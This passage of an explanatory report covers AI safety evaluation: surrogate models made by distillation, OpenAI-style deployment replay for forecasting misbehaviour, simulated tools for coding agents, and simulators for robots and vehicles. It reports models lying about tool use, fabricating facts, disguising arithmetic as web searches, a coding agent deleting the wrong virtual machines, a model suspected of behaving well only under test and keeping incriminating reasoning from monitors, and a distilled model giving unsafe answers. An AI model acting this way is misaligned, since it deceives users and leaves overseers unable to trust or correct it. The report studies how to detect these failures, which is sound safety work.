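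The same happened with text. A teacher that classified film reviews as positive or negative was right 79.4% of the time, its student was right 80.4% of the time, and they agreed on 86.5% of reviews. Because there were only two possible answers, exactly one of the two models was right whenever they disagreed. The student therefore repeated only about 65% of the teacher's mistakes, and about a third of its own mistakes were on reviews the teacher had classified correctly. With a group of five teachers, agreement rose to 90.8% and the share of repeated mistakes to about 77%.

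The student's size explains little of this, since doubling its depth raised agreement by only two or three points. The main obstacle was the training process. In a simplified version of the experiment, the student matched the teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement came close to 100% only when the researchers started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's trained weights, with at least 37.5% from the teacher. This method requires the original's weights, and an assessor who has those can run the original instead of a surrogate.

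Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) studied whether more data closes the gap in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained image-recognition students on between 0.02 and 20 times as much data as the teacher had. As the data grew, the students' rates of agreement with the teacher on training images and on new images converged, and the difference between them roughly halved each time the data quadrupled. However, the rates converged on a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. The researchers caution that they had not tuned the training settings, which suited the smaller networks especially badly.

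Unlike Stanton and colleagues, they found that students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more accuracy from distillation. But higher temperatures made students more accurate on new images while lowering their agreement with the teacher on training images, so the settings that make a student most accurate may not make it the best surrogate.

Distillation can copy a model's mistakes well when the task is narrow and data is plentiful. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teacher models into five kinds of student, using 1.2 million examples. The models predict whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. Students repeated even mistakes that only their own teacher made, which general competence cannot explain. Yet every student of the weakest teacher outperformed it, partly because the training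 also included the correct answers. A surrogate that outperforms the original like this would understate the original's risk.

### Language models and agents

A language model trained to imitate another, its teacher, can give the same answer through different reasoning. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained student models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in this way. On two sets of simple arithmetic problems, small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher up to 89.1% and 94.5% of the time. The researchers also measured how much the wording of the students' reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. Distillation increased this overlap, but students whose reasoning was closer to the teacher's were not noticeably more accurate. Agreement on final answers also fell as students got larger,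 so a larger surrogate may not be more faithful. For an agent, differences in the steps can matter as much as differences in the result, because a step such as deleting a file can itself do harm.

Results from image models may not carry over to language models. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation made image models' internal representations more like their teacher's. But with language models trained on books, distilled students were often less like the teacher internally than students trained on the text alone.

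Language-model surrogates can also differ from one another. Cui and Pei made small random changes to a student model's starting weights before distilling GPT-2 into it. The students' replies became less similar to GPT-2's and varied more from student to student. Two builders who follow the same procedure could therefore get different risk estimates. Building several surrogates gives some idea of the error. If one gives a failure rate of 2% and another gives 6%, at least one is off by two percentage points or more. Surrogates that agree may still share the same bias.

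Their best distillation method, with five replies per question, raised the correlation (R²) between GPT-2's variability and the student's to 0.152. A student fine-tuned directly, without distillation, served much like a control and reached 0.151, so on this measure even the best distillation brought the student hardly any closer to GPT-2 than ordinary training did.

Testers often average the divergence over every token in a long reply, but a few tokens can cause most of the difference in performance. In *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher model took over from the student at the 9% of positions where their predictions differed most. The average score was then 60.31%, compared with 60.63% for the teacher alone. A surrogate could match the original closely at the other 91% of positions and still perform very differently.

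Close agreement on most tokens is also common in answers that turn out wrong. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that 68% of all tokens in its students' answers were both in incorrect answers and ones on which student and teacher nearly agreed. Correct answers contained 26.6% of the low-divergence tokens and 21.3% of the high-divergence tokens. A single mistake can make an answer wrong even if the models agree on almost every other word. A tester should therefore compare the outcomes of whole runs as well as the token-by-token predictions.

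*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how often coding agents take each kind of action. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixtures of actions and 1 for mixtures with nothing in common. An agent distilled from Claude 3.7 had a divergence of 0.25 from its teacher, about half the usual distance between two models. The two also shared a habit of running a test immediately after creating a file. This is good evidence of imitation, but it concerns the overall mixture of actions, and two agents with identical mixtures could still act differently on every task.

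### Why 99% agreement says little about rare failures

Suppose the original fails on 0.1% of inputs and the surrogate gives the same answer on 99%. The surrogate's failure rate can then be anywhere from 0 to 1.1%. It is 0 if the two differ on every input where the original fails, and the surrogate answers harmlessly on the full 1% where they differ. It is 1.1% if the surrogate repeats every failure of the original and also fails on every input where they differ.

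If the original fails on a share f of inputs and the surrogate disagrees with it on a share d, the surrogate's failure rate lies between f − d (or 0, if that is negative) and f + d. A disagreement of 1% hardly matters when f is 30%. But when f is 0.1%, a surrogate that never fails could still agree with the original on 99.9% of inputs, and guaranteeing an estimate within a tenth of the true rate would require 99.99% agreement.

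A surrogate can give the same verdict as the original, harmful or harmless, on 99% of inputs and still greatly overestimate the failure rate. If the original fails on 0.1% of inputs and the verdicts differ on 1%, missed failures can account for at most 0.1% of inputs, so false alarms must account for at least 0.9%. The surrogate's failure rate is then at least nine times the true one.

Measuring agreement on failures directly requires a collection of real failures. If the original fails in 0.1% of runs, finding 100 failures by random testing takes about 100,000 runs. Those runs would already give the failure rate to within about 10%, without any surrogate. Measuring agreement in situations where the original fails often is more practical. If the original fails in 30% of conversations where the user plays down an emergency, about 330 such conversations will supply 100 failures.

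There is also reason to expect a surrogate to be least faithful in unusual situations. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026), Shubham, Vyas and colleagues point out that training data may contain few examples relevant to truthfulness or ethics, and that a small student may use its limited capacity on more common patterns. Its overall accuracy can then stay close to the teacher's while its behaviour in those areas changes. A student in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) matched its teacher on ordinary questions but gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher.

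### Small changes to the input

A surrogate may agree with the original on one input and disagree on another that is almost the same. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in image classifiers, with the original as "teacher" and the surrogate as "student". It measured the share of test images on which the two agreed and a computer search found no small change that made them disagree. The teachers had been trained to withstand such changes.

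With ordinary distillation, the share for handwritten digits was 96.3% when the search could alter each pixel by up to 2.5% of the brightness range. It fell to 68.7% when the limit was 20%. For small colour photographs, it fell from 60% with changes of up to 1.6% to 13% with changes of up to 7.8%.

These are worst-case figures, since a single bad change is enough to count an image as a disagreement. Random changes would make the two models disagree less often. But a tester who searches a surrogate for failures is deliberately looking for bad cases, and may find inputs where only the surrogate fails. A tester of a chatbot surrogate should therefore also check whether it agrees with the original on reworded messages, including ones with misspelt medicine names.

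As a remedy, Lamb and colleagues search during training for the small change that makes teacher and student differ most, then train the student to match the teacher there. At the largest changes, this raised the share from 68.7% to 91.1% for digits and from 13% to 43% for photographs. The search follows the gradients of both networks, so it requires access to the original's internals, which an assessor of a commercial system rarely has.

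The researchers also calculated guaranteed limits on how far the two models' confidence could differ. For photographs with changes of up to 4.7%, the average limit was 0.99 even with the improved training, which is almost useless because the difference can't exceed 1.

### What a poor copy is still good for

A surrogate with the wrong failure rates may still rank situations correctly by how often the original fails in them. Suppose the original fails 30%, 10% and 1% of the time in three types of situation, and the surrogate 15%, 5% and 0.5%. The surrogate's rates are all half the original's, but the ranking is the same, so a tester who can study only one type will choose the one where the original fails most often.

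A fidelity check should also test whether the surrogate ranks inputs in the same order as the original. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains student models to predict how much a language model's answers to a prompt will vary. It measures fidelity by how well a student's ranking of 1,000 prompts matches their ranking by actual variation. Students with more faithful rankings were generally better at detecting hallucinations (correlation 0.65).

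Evaluators can also use a surrogate to choose which scenarios to test on the original. Suppose the original fails in 100 of 100,000 scenarios, and the surrogate flags 1,000 scenarios that include 60 of those failures. Running the original on the flagged scenarios finds 60 failures in 1,000 runs, where random testing would find about one. This surrogate matches the original on 99% of scenarios, but it gives a failure rate of 1%, ten times the true figure. It is therefore as unreliable for estimating the rate as the surrogate in the earlier example.

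It also misses 40 failures, which the tester cannot find by running the original only on the flagged scenarios. The tester also has to run the original on a random sample of the unflagged scenarios, and can use the results to correct the surrogate's estimate statistically.

How much fidelity a surrogate needs therefore depends on its use:

| Use of the surrogate | What has to match the original | Does the use survive low fidelity? |
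|---|---|---|
| Proposing scenarios to test on the original | Some of the failures | Yes: false alarms only cost extra runs |
| Ranking types of situation by risk | The order of the failure rates | Yes, if runs of the original confirm the order |
| Estimating a common failure rate | Most outcomes, with disagreement much smaller than the rate | Only as a rough range |
| Comparing two versions of the original | The difference between the versions | No, if surrogates of the same version differ by as much |
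| Estimating a rare failure rate | Nearly every outcome | No |
| Showing that the original has no serious failures | Every serious failure | No |

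## Can replayed conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A developer preparing to release a chatbot model has the model itself, so it does not need a surrogate, but it does not yet have the model's future users. Deployment replay, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, uses recorded conversations in their place. The new model writes every reply itself, which avoids the errors of distillation and cloning. But the conversations come from another model's users, and the software that runs the replay may differ from the live product.

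*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much those differences matter. The researchers work at OpenAI and used its models and private data. They compared their forecasts with what the models did after release, so the study measures the sim-to-real gap, the difference between results in simulation and in real use.

### The five steps

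Call the candidate model X and the model now in use Y.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. What remains is called a prefix.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
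4. Add any important finds to the list, and fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour. (A grader is a language model with instructions for deciding whether a reply counts.) The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X.

The researchers write r(X → Y) for the rate of a misbehaviour when X answers prefixes from Y's users, and r(X) for the rate in X's real use. They forecast that the two will be equal. Finally, they check how close the two rates were, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and whether the list missed anything important.

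Because the prefixes are sampled at random, each situation appears among them about as often as in real use, including situations no tester anticipated. The method forecasts a separate rate for each kind of misbehaviour and does not weight the rates by severity.

### Sixty forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each of the last three models, the researchers used conversations with earlier models to forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, making 60 forecasts in total. Eleven categories covered content that OpenAI's rules forbid or restrict, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly covered dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the output of a tool. For these nine, the grader could also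 read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' apps and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how, for example, a company's health chatbot built on the same model would behave.

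The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods. The first uses OpenAI's existing tests of each model on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Models fail far more often on these than in normal use, so for each of the nine categories where it was possible, the researchers fitted a line relating test results to real rates for three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The second method was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

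### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, while GPT-5.2's rates, used unchanged as forecasts, correlate at about 0.87.

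Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a stricter test of replay. In the nine categories that challenging prompts also cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and challenging prompts did so for 7. In the remaining case, replay predicted that forbidden sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

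Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were in extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, so the prompts predicted neither a rise nor a fall. Counting these as misses is fair, because a test that never registers a failure is a poor guide to changes in the real rate. Without extremism, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and challenging prompts 7 times, so replay's advantage rests on few cases. When small changes are also counted, replay was right 20 times out of 27 and challenging prompts 16 times.

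For direction, the researchers compared the new model's rate in replay with the old model's rate in replay, so any bias that affects both equally cancels out. Forecasting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
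| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which no one could have predicted from the old rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common.

To compare the methods across categories, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast p a score based on the real rate q:

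score = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

A lower score is better, and the score is lowest when p equals q. Replay scored better than challenging prompts in six of nine categories, and its average score was also better (p-value 0.047). Compared with assuming that nothing would change, replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The researchers tested this difference in averages by reversing the sign of the score differences in every possible combination of categories. About 66% of the combinations were at least as favourable to replay as the real result (p-value 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that replay is better overall than using the previous model's rates.

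The average depends heavily on a few categories, because a prediction that is off by a factor of two counts about 100 times as much when the misbehaviour is 100 times as common. Excluding the fabricated facts category would have given replay the better average, while excluding lying about tools would have made its deficit two and a half times as large.

Replay was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The researchers point out that replay therefore did better where it mattered, but this comparison favours replay because it picks out the cases in which "no change" was badly wrong. Before release, a developer has only the forecasts and does not know which cases those will be. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the old real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast was closer to the true rate in four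 of these, and the old rate was closer in the other four. A large forecast change was therefore worth investigating, but it did not yet justify believing the new number.

### What "outcome-blinded" meant

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real results. They call the second set "outcome-blinded" because they had not seen the results when they made it, although the model had been in use for weeks by then.

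This protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit the answers. However, the improved version did not exist when the decision to release GPT-5.4 was made, so the March forecasts are a better guide to how well the method would have helped with that decision. They beat challenging prompts in seven of nine categories, but the difference in average score could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and they showed no gain over the old rates (p = 0.64).

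The researchers also found two mistakes after seeing the results. One had made the challenging-prompts method look worse than it was. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Correcting the mistakes weakened both results in replay's favour. The p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047 for the comparison with challenging prompts, and from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with the old rates. The researchers say that the first result, though still statistically significant, should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

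### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The method's best success and its worst failure both involve this behaviour, which was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

When they later ran the automated audit on GPT-5.1's replies to conversations with GPT-5, it found the behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have caught it before release, even though it first appeared in GPT-5.1 and nobody was looking for it. But this is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how many others an audit would miss.

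For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers had predicted that none would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and almost certainly at least ten times. But the conclusion that no new kind exceeds this rate assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears ten times or more.

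The replay forecast was that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, because in 200,000 replies the predicted rate would produce about three cases and the real rate about 70. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11 per 100,000, so a developer relying on the forecast would have thought that the problem had shrunk by about 85% when it had roughly tripled.

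### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software behaves differently from the live product, or because the new model's users have different conversations from the old model's. The researchers separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

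The left side compares the forecast with the real rate. The first bracket changes only the prefixes, so it measures prefix shift. The second keeps the model and its users the same and compares replay with reality, so it measures the mismatch between the two environments. The two errors can partly cancel. If the replay software halves a rate and the old prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 75% of the true rate, an error of 25%, while either problem alone would cause an error of 50%.

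Environment mismatch caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected.

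This is encouraging, because developers can fix software more easily than they can foresee how people will use a new model. They can also measure the mismatch before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. They can measure prefix shift only after the release. It was small here for models released a few months apart that worked in much the same way, but it could be much larger for a model that can do something new, because people would start asking for it.

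In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replay should reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. The researchers measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2, replaying the model on its own users' conversations:

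| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model classes the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests ranged from competition mathematics to scenarios designed to get a model to deceive people. The classifier mostly identified them by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

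These are strong results for chat, but they don't show that replay is undetectable. The classifier had to identify tests in general and never had to distinguish a replayed conversation from the original. The last two measures also miss any awareness that the model does not express in its reasoning.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other computers, and each result depends on the state of those systems at the time. An unreleased model cannot safely use the live systems, because it might delete the data or leak the passwords that the test is meant to protect.

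Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, choosing tasks for which they could recover the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 played the tools. The simulator had four resources:

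- The original run. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, including any temporary breakdown of a service. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run many commands there and return the real output.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a typical result looks like.
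- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look something up but cannot change it.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge could only guess and would pick the simulated ending half the time. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all four.

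The score depends on the judge. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the simulator was in effect tuned to fool this judge, and a stronger one might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. A better check is to compare how often the agent misbehaves in replay and in reality. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its misalignment rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real rates.

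The simulator is also least reliable when the new agent does something the old one never tried, because the original run is then of little help. The new dangerous behaviour that testers most need to find is likely to be of this kind.

### A test that outsiders can run

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the ChatGPT study because the conversations are private. The researchers therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats.

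GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 WildChat prefixes. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Besides lacking the private data, outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

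*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

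Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 as a judge to look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings almost matched (correlation 0.97). They don't know whether both tests detect dangerous tendencies or mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They tried a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this can't rule out the bias.

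WildChat is thus useful for roughly ranking chatbots, but an error factor of 11 is too large for an auditor who has to decide whether a failure rate is acceptable. For other companies' models, an auditor cannot tell how large the error is unless those companies compare the forecasts with their private data.

### What replay leaves out

Replay can't measure rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Testers can sample dangerous situations more heavily and correct for it afterwards, as a later section explains, but this helps only if the old conversations contain situations that trigger the failure.

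The graders can also be wrong, and the study's comparisons would not reveal their errors. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after release, so if they miss half of all lies, both figures are half the true rate and still match. The close matches therefore show only that replay predicts what the graders will report after release.Aside from these matches, separate evidence is needed to establish that the graders are right, and their accuracy on deception depends on models continuing to reveal their intentions in their reasoning.

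Finally, each replay stops after one reply, so it could miss failures like those of the health chatbots that gave way when users argued. If a real user argued with the old model, replay can include that argument, but the disputed advice is the old model's. Replay cannot show how a user would respond to the new model's own advice, or whether the new model would stick to it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early trials with several turns. That may hold for average rates in ordinary chat but not for failures that build up over a conversation. Testing for those failures requires a simulated user.

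### Use in later releases

OpenAI has used replay in the safety reports, or system cards, that it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. Replay forecast that GPT-5.5 would fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that its privacy software was part of the reason, because removing personal details from a conversation can lead the grader to see fabrications that aren't there.

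Those forecasts were never fairly checked against reality. By the time OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had changed the replay software so much that the old forecasts could not be compared with the new measurements. The fifth step makes replay more than another test score, and it requires a developer to keep running the old measuring procedure even after building a better one.

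The new software seemed more accurate. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI forecast 40% more forbidden sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and no calculator hacking.

Replay also showed that Sol, working as a coding agent, more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees. In one real case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it wiped three others instead, possibly destroying unsaved work. The agreement between replay and monitoring is good evidence for the method. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on an older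 model's traffic.

For its next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol received 73. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but evaluation awareness was more common this time, appearing in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. A judge comparing real and simulated endings picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers that score more informative than the awareness rates, because several different models had produced the original runs.

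The AI news outlet Transformer reported concerns that Astra might be behaving well only to pass OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI's replay partly addresses this, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. But OpenAI used the chain of thought to identify both awareness and misalignment, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the grader no longer detects. Checking the forecast against Astra's real use would not reveal this if the grader still relied on the chain of thought, so OpenAI would also need to check what the agent did to files, accounts and permissions.

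## How are the surroundings and users of an AI system simulated?

A recorded conversation can't react to what a new model does, so to study a whole run, testers need an environment model, which simulates the part of the world that the AI system observes and acts on. It has to respond to everything the system does, including actions that don't appear in any recording.

In the loop described earlier, the real system can serve as π. The environment model must then supply the observations (ψ) and the results of each action (δ). For a robot arm, ψ produces the camera image and δ determines whether a glass slips out of the gripper. For a chatbot, the state includes what the user knows and wants, but ψ passes on only what the user has typed. δ produces the user's next message.

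Testers have four main ways to build these functions:

| Environment model | What comes from measurement | What remains a guess | How errors build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written simulator | Maps, sizes, speeds, the rules of known software | Friction, other people's reactions | Small physical errors add up until a near miss becomes a collision, or the reverse |
| Scene rebuilt from images | Shapes and appearance | Hidden surfaces, weight, friction | Images get worse as the system moves away from where the camera was |
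| Learned world model | Recordings of past actions and their results | Results of actions that are rare in the recordings | Each predicted frame or text becomes the input for the next prediction |
| Language model playing a person | The person's task, sometimes samples of real conversations | What the person understands and will put up with | One unrealistic reply changes the rest of the conversation |

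### Why playback is not enough

*AETHER* (2026), a testing system for self-driving software, reports that when recorded traffic is replayed, collisions caused by the simulation are systematically attributed to the software under test. For example, the software may brake early for a pedestrian while another car is close behind. That car keeps to its recorded path and runs into the braking car, although a real driver would probably have braked too. A tester who counted these collisions would overestimate the risk.

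Replay is still useful for checking sensors. *DrivIng* (2026) describes a digital copy of a real driving route that can run in two modes. In exact replay, every vehicle is where it was in reality, so researchers can compare the simulated sensor readings directly with the real ones. In interactive mode, the scene can develop differently, so the builder has to guess how drivers would have reacted to situations they never faced.

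### Hand-written simulators

A hand-written simulator calculates δ from rules, such as equations of motion for a car or a formula for how drivers keep their distance. Its results are repeatable, and a tester can look up the rule behind any of them. But somebody has to measure or guess the numbers in the rules. A car braking hard from 50 km/h stops in about 14 metres if the grip between tyre and road is 0.7, and in about 16.4 metres if it is 0.6. With the wrong value, a simulated car could stop just short of a pedestrian it would have hit in reality.

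One way to avoid guessing is to include part of the real system in the simulation. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) connects a physical car by radio to two simulators, CARLA, which models streets and vehicles, and SUMO, which models traffic. The real car's movements control a "shadow" car in the simulation, and the simulated traffic influences the real car. The tyres, brakes and radio delays are therefore real, but the other road users are simulated, so the tests cannot hurt them. Data flows automatically in both directions, so this is a digital twin even under the engineers' strict scheme. However, the platform runs no faster than real time, which rules out the millions of runs needed to measure rare failures.

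Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, proposes a twin that would learn from its own tests. It would collect data from roads, rebuild the traffic in a simulator, test the driving software there and add the most dangerous scenes to a library for further testing. To find those scenes, Liu gives each point around the car a risk score. Another vehicle contributes

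R = exp(−d² / 2σ²) · (1 + λ · Δv)

where d is the distance from that point to the vehicle, Δv is the relative speed, and σ and λ are settings that the builder chooses. At 20 metres, with no difference in speed, R is 0.14 if σ is 10 metres and 0.61 if σ is 20 metres. Liu recommends calibrating the scoring against traffic rules, the vehicle's limits and accident statistics. Even then, the score is a way of ranking scenes and does not give the probability of a crash. Liu evaluated the method only in simulation, so there is no evidence yet that the scenes it ranks highest are the most dangerous on real roads.

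For AI agents that work on computers, builders can often assemble the environment from real software. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows what the models can do unopposed. The risk to a defended company also depends on how soon its staff would notice the intruder and how they would respond, which the test did not measure.

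### Rebuilding a scene from photographs

Building a realistic scene by hand takes a lot of work. The *DrivIng* route contains more than 1,200 handmade buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. A newer method, Gaussian splatting, builds a scene from photographs. It represents the scene as many small, soft-edged, coloured blobs in three-dimensional space and adjusts them until images of the blobs match the photographs. A computer can then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a picture.

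In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) used this method to study when a robot arm fails. The arm had learned to pick things up by imitating demonstrations, and such robots often fail when an object is moved slightly. To find where the failures start, they needed many examples of failure, which would have been slow and dangerous to collect on the real arm. They took 100 photographs of the scene in about 5 minutes, and a computer built the twin from them in another 15. They then added a model of how the arm's joints move and ran the robot's own control software in the simulated scene.

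The researchers disturbed the runs by moving objects up to 5 cm and turning them up to 30°, adding random noise, and pushing the robot towards situations where it was close to failing. They collected about 500 runs for each task, and about 40% ended in failure.

The researchers chose disturbances that would produce failures, because a mixture with many failures is useful for training a monitor. That 40% is therefore not an estimate of how often the robot would fail in use.

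The monitor scores each moment of a run by whether the object is in view, whether it looks as it did in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. It then predicts the lowest score in the rest of the run:

Q(now) = min(score now, γ · Q(next))

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the influence of later moments. If the remaining scores are 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, their average of 0.3 looks safe, but the lowest is −0.2, and one bad moment can be enough to drop a glass. When Q gets close to zero on the real robot, the monitor changes the planned movement in the direction that raises Q. In tests on the real arm, the control software failed when the researchers disturbed the scene, but with the monitor it completed its tasks consistently.

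While the real robot works, a camera on its wrist also keeps updating the positions of objects in the twin. This live data link makes TAIL-Safe a better example of CSIRO's idea of a twin that helps prevent failures during operation than the driving simulators CSIRO lists.

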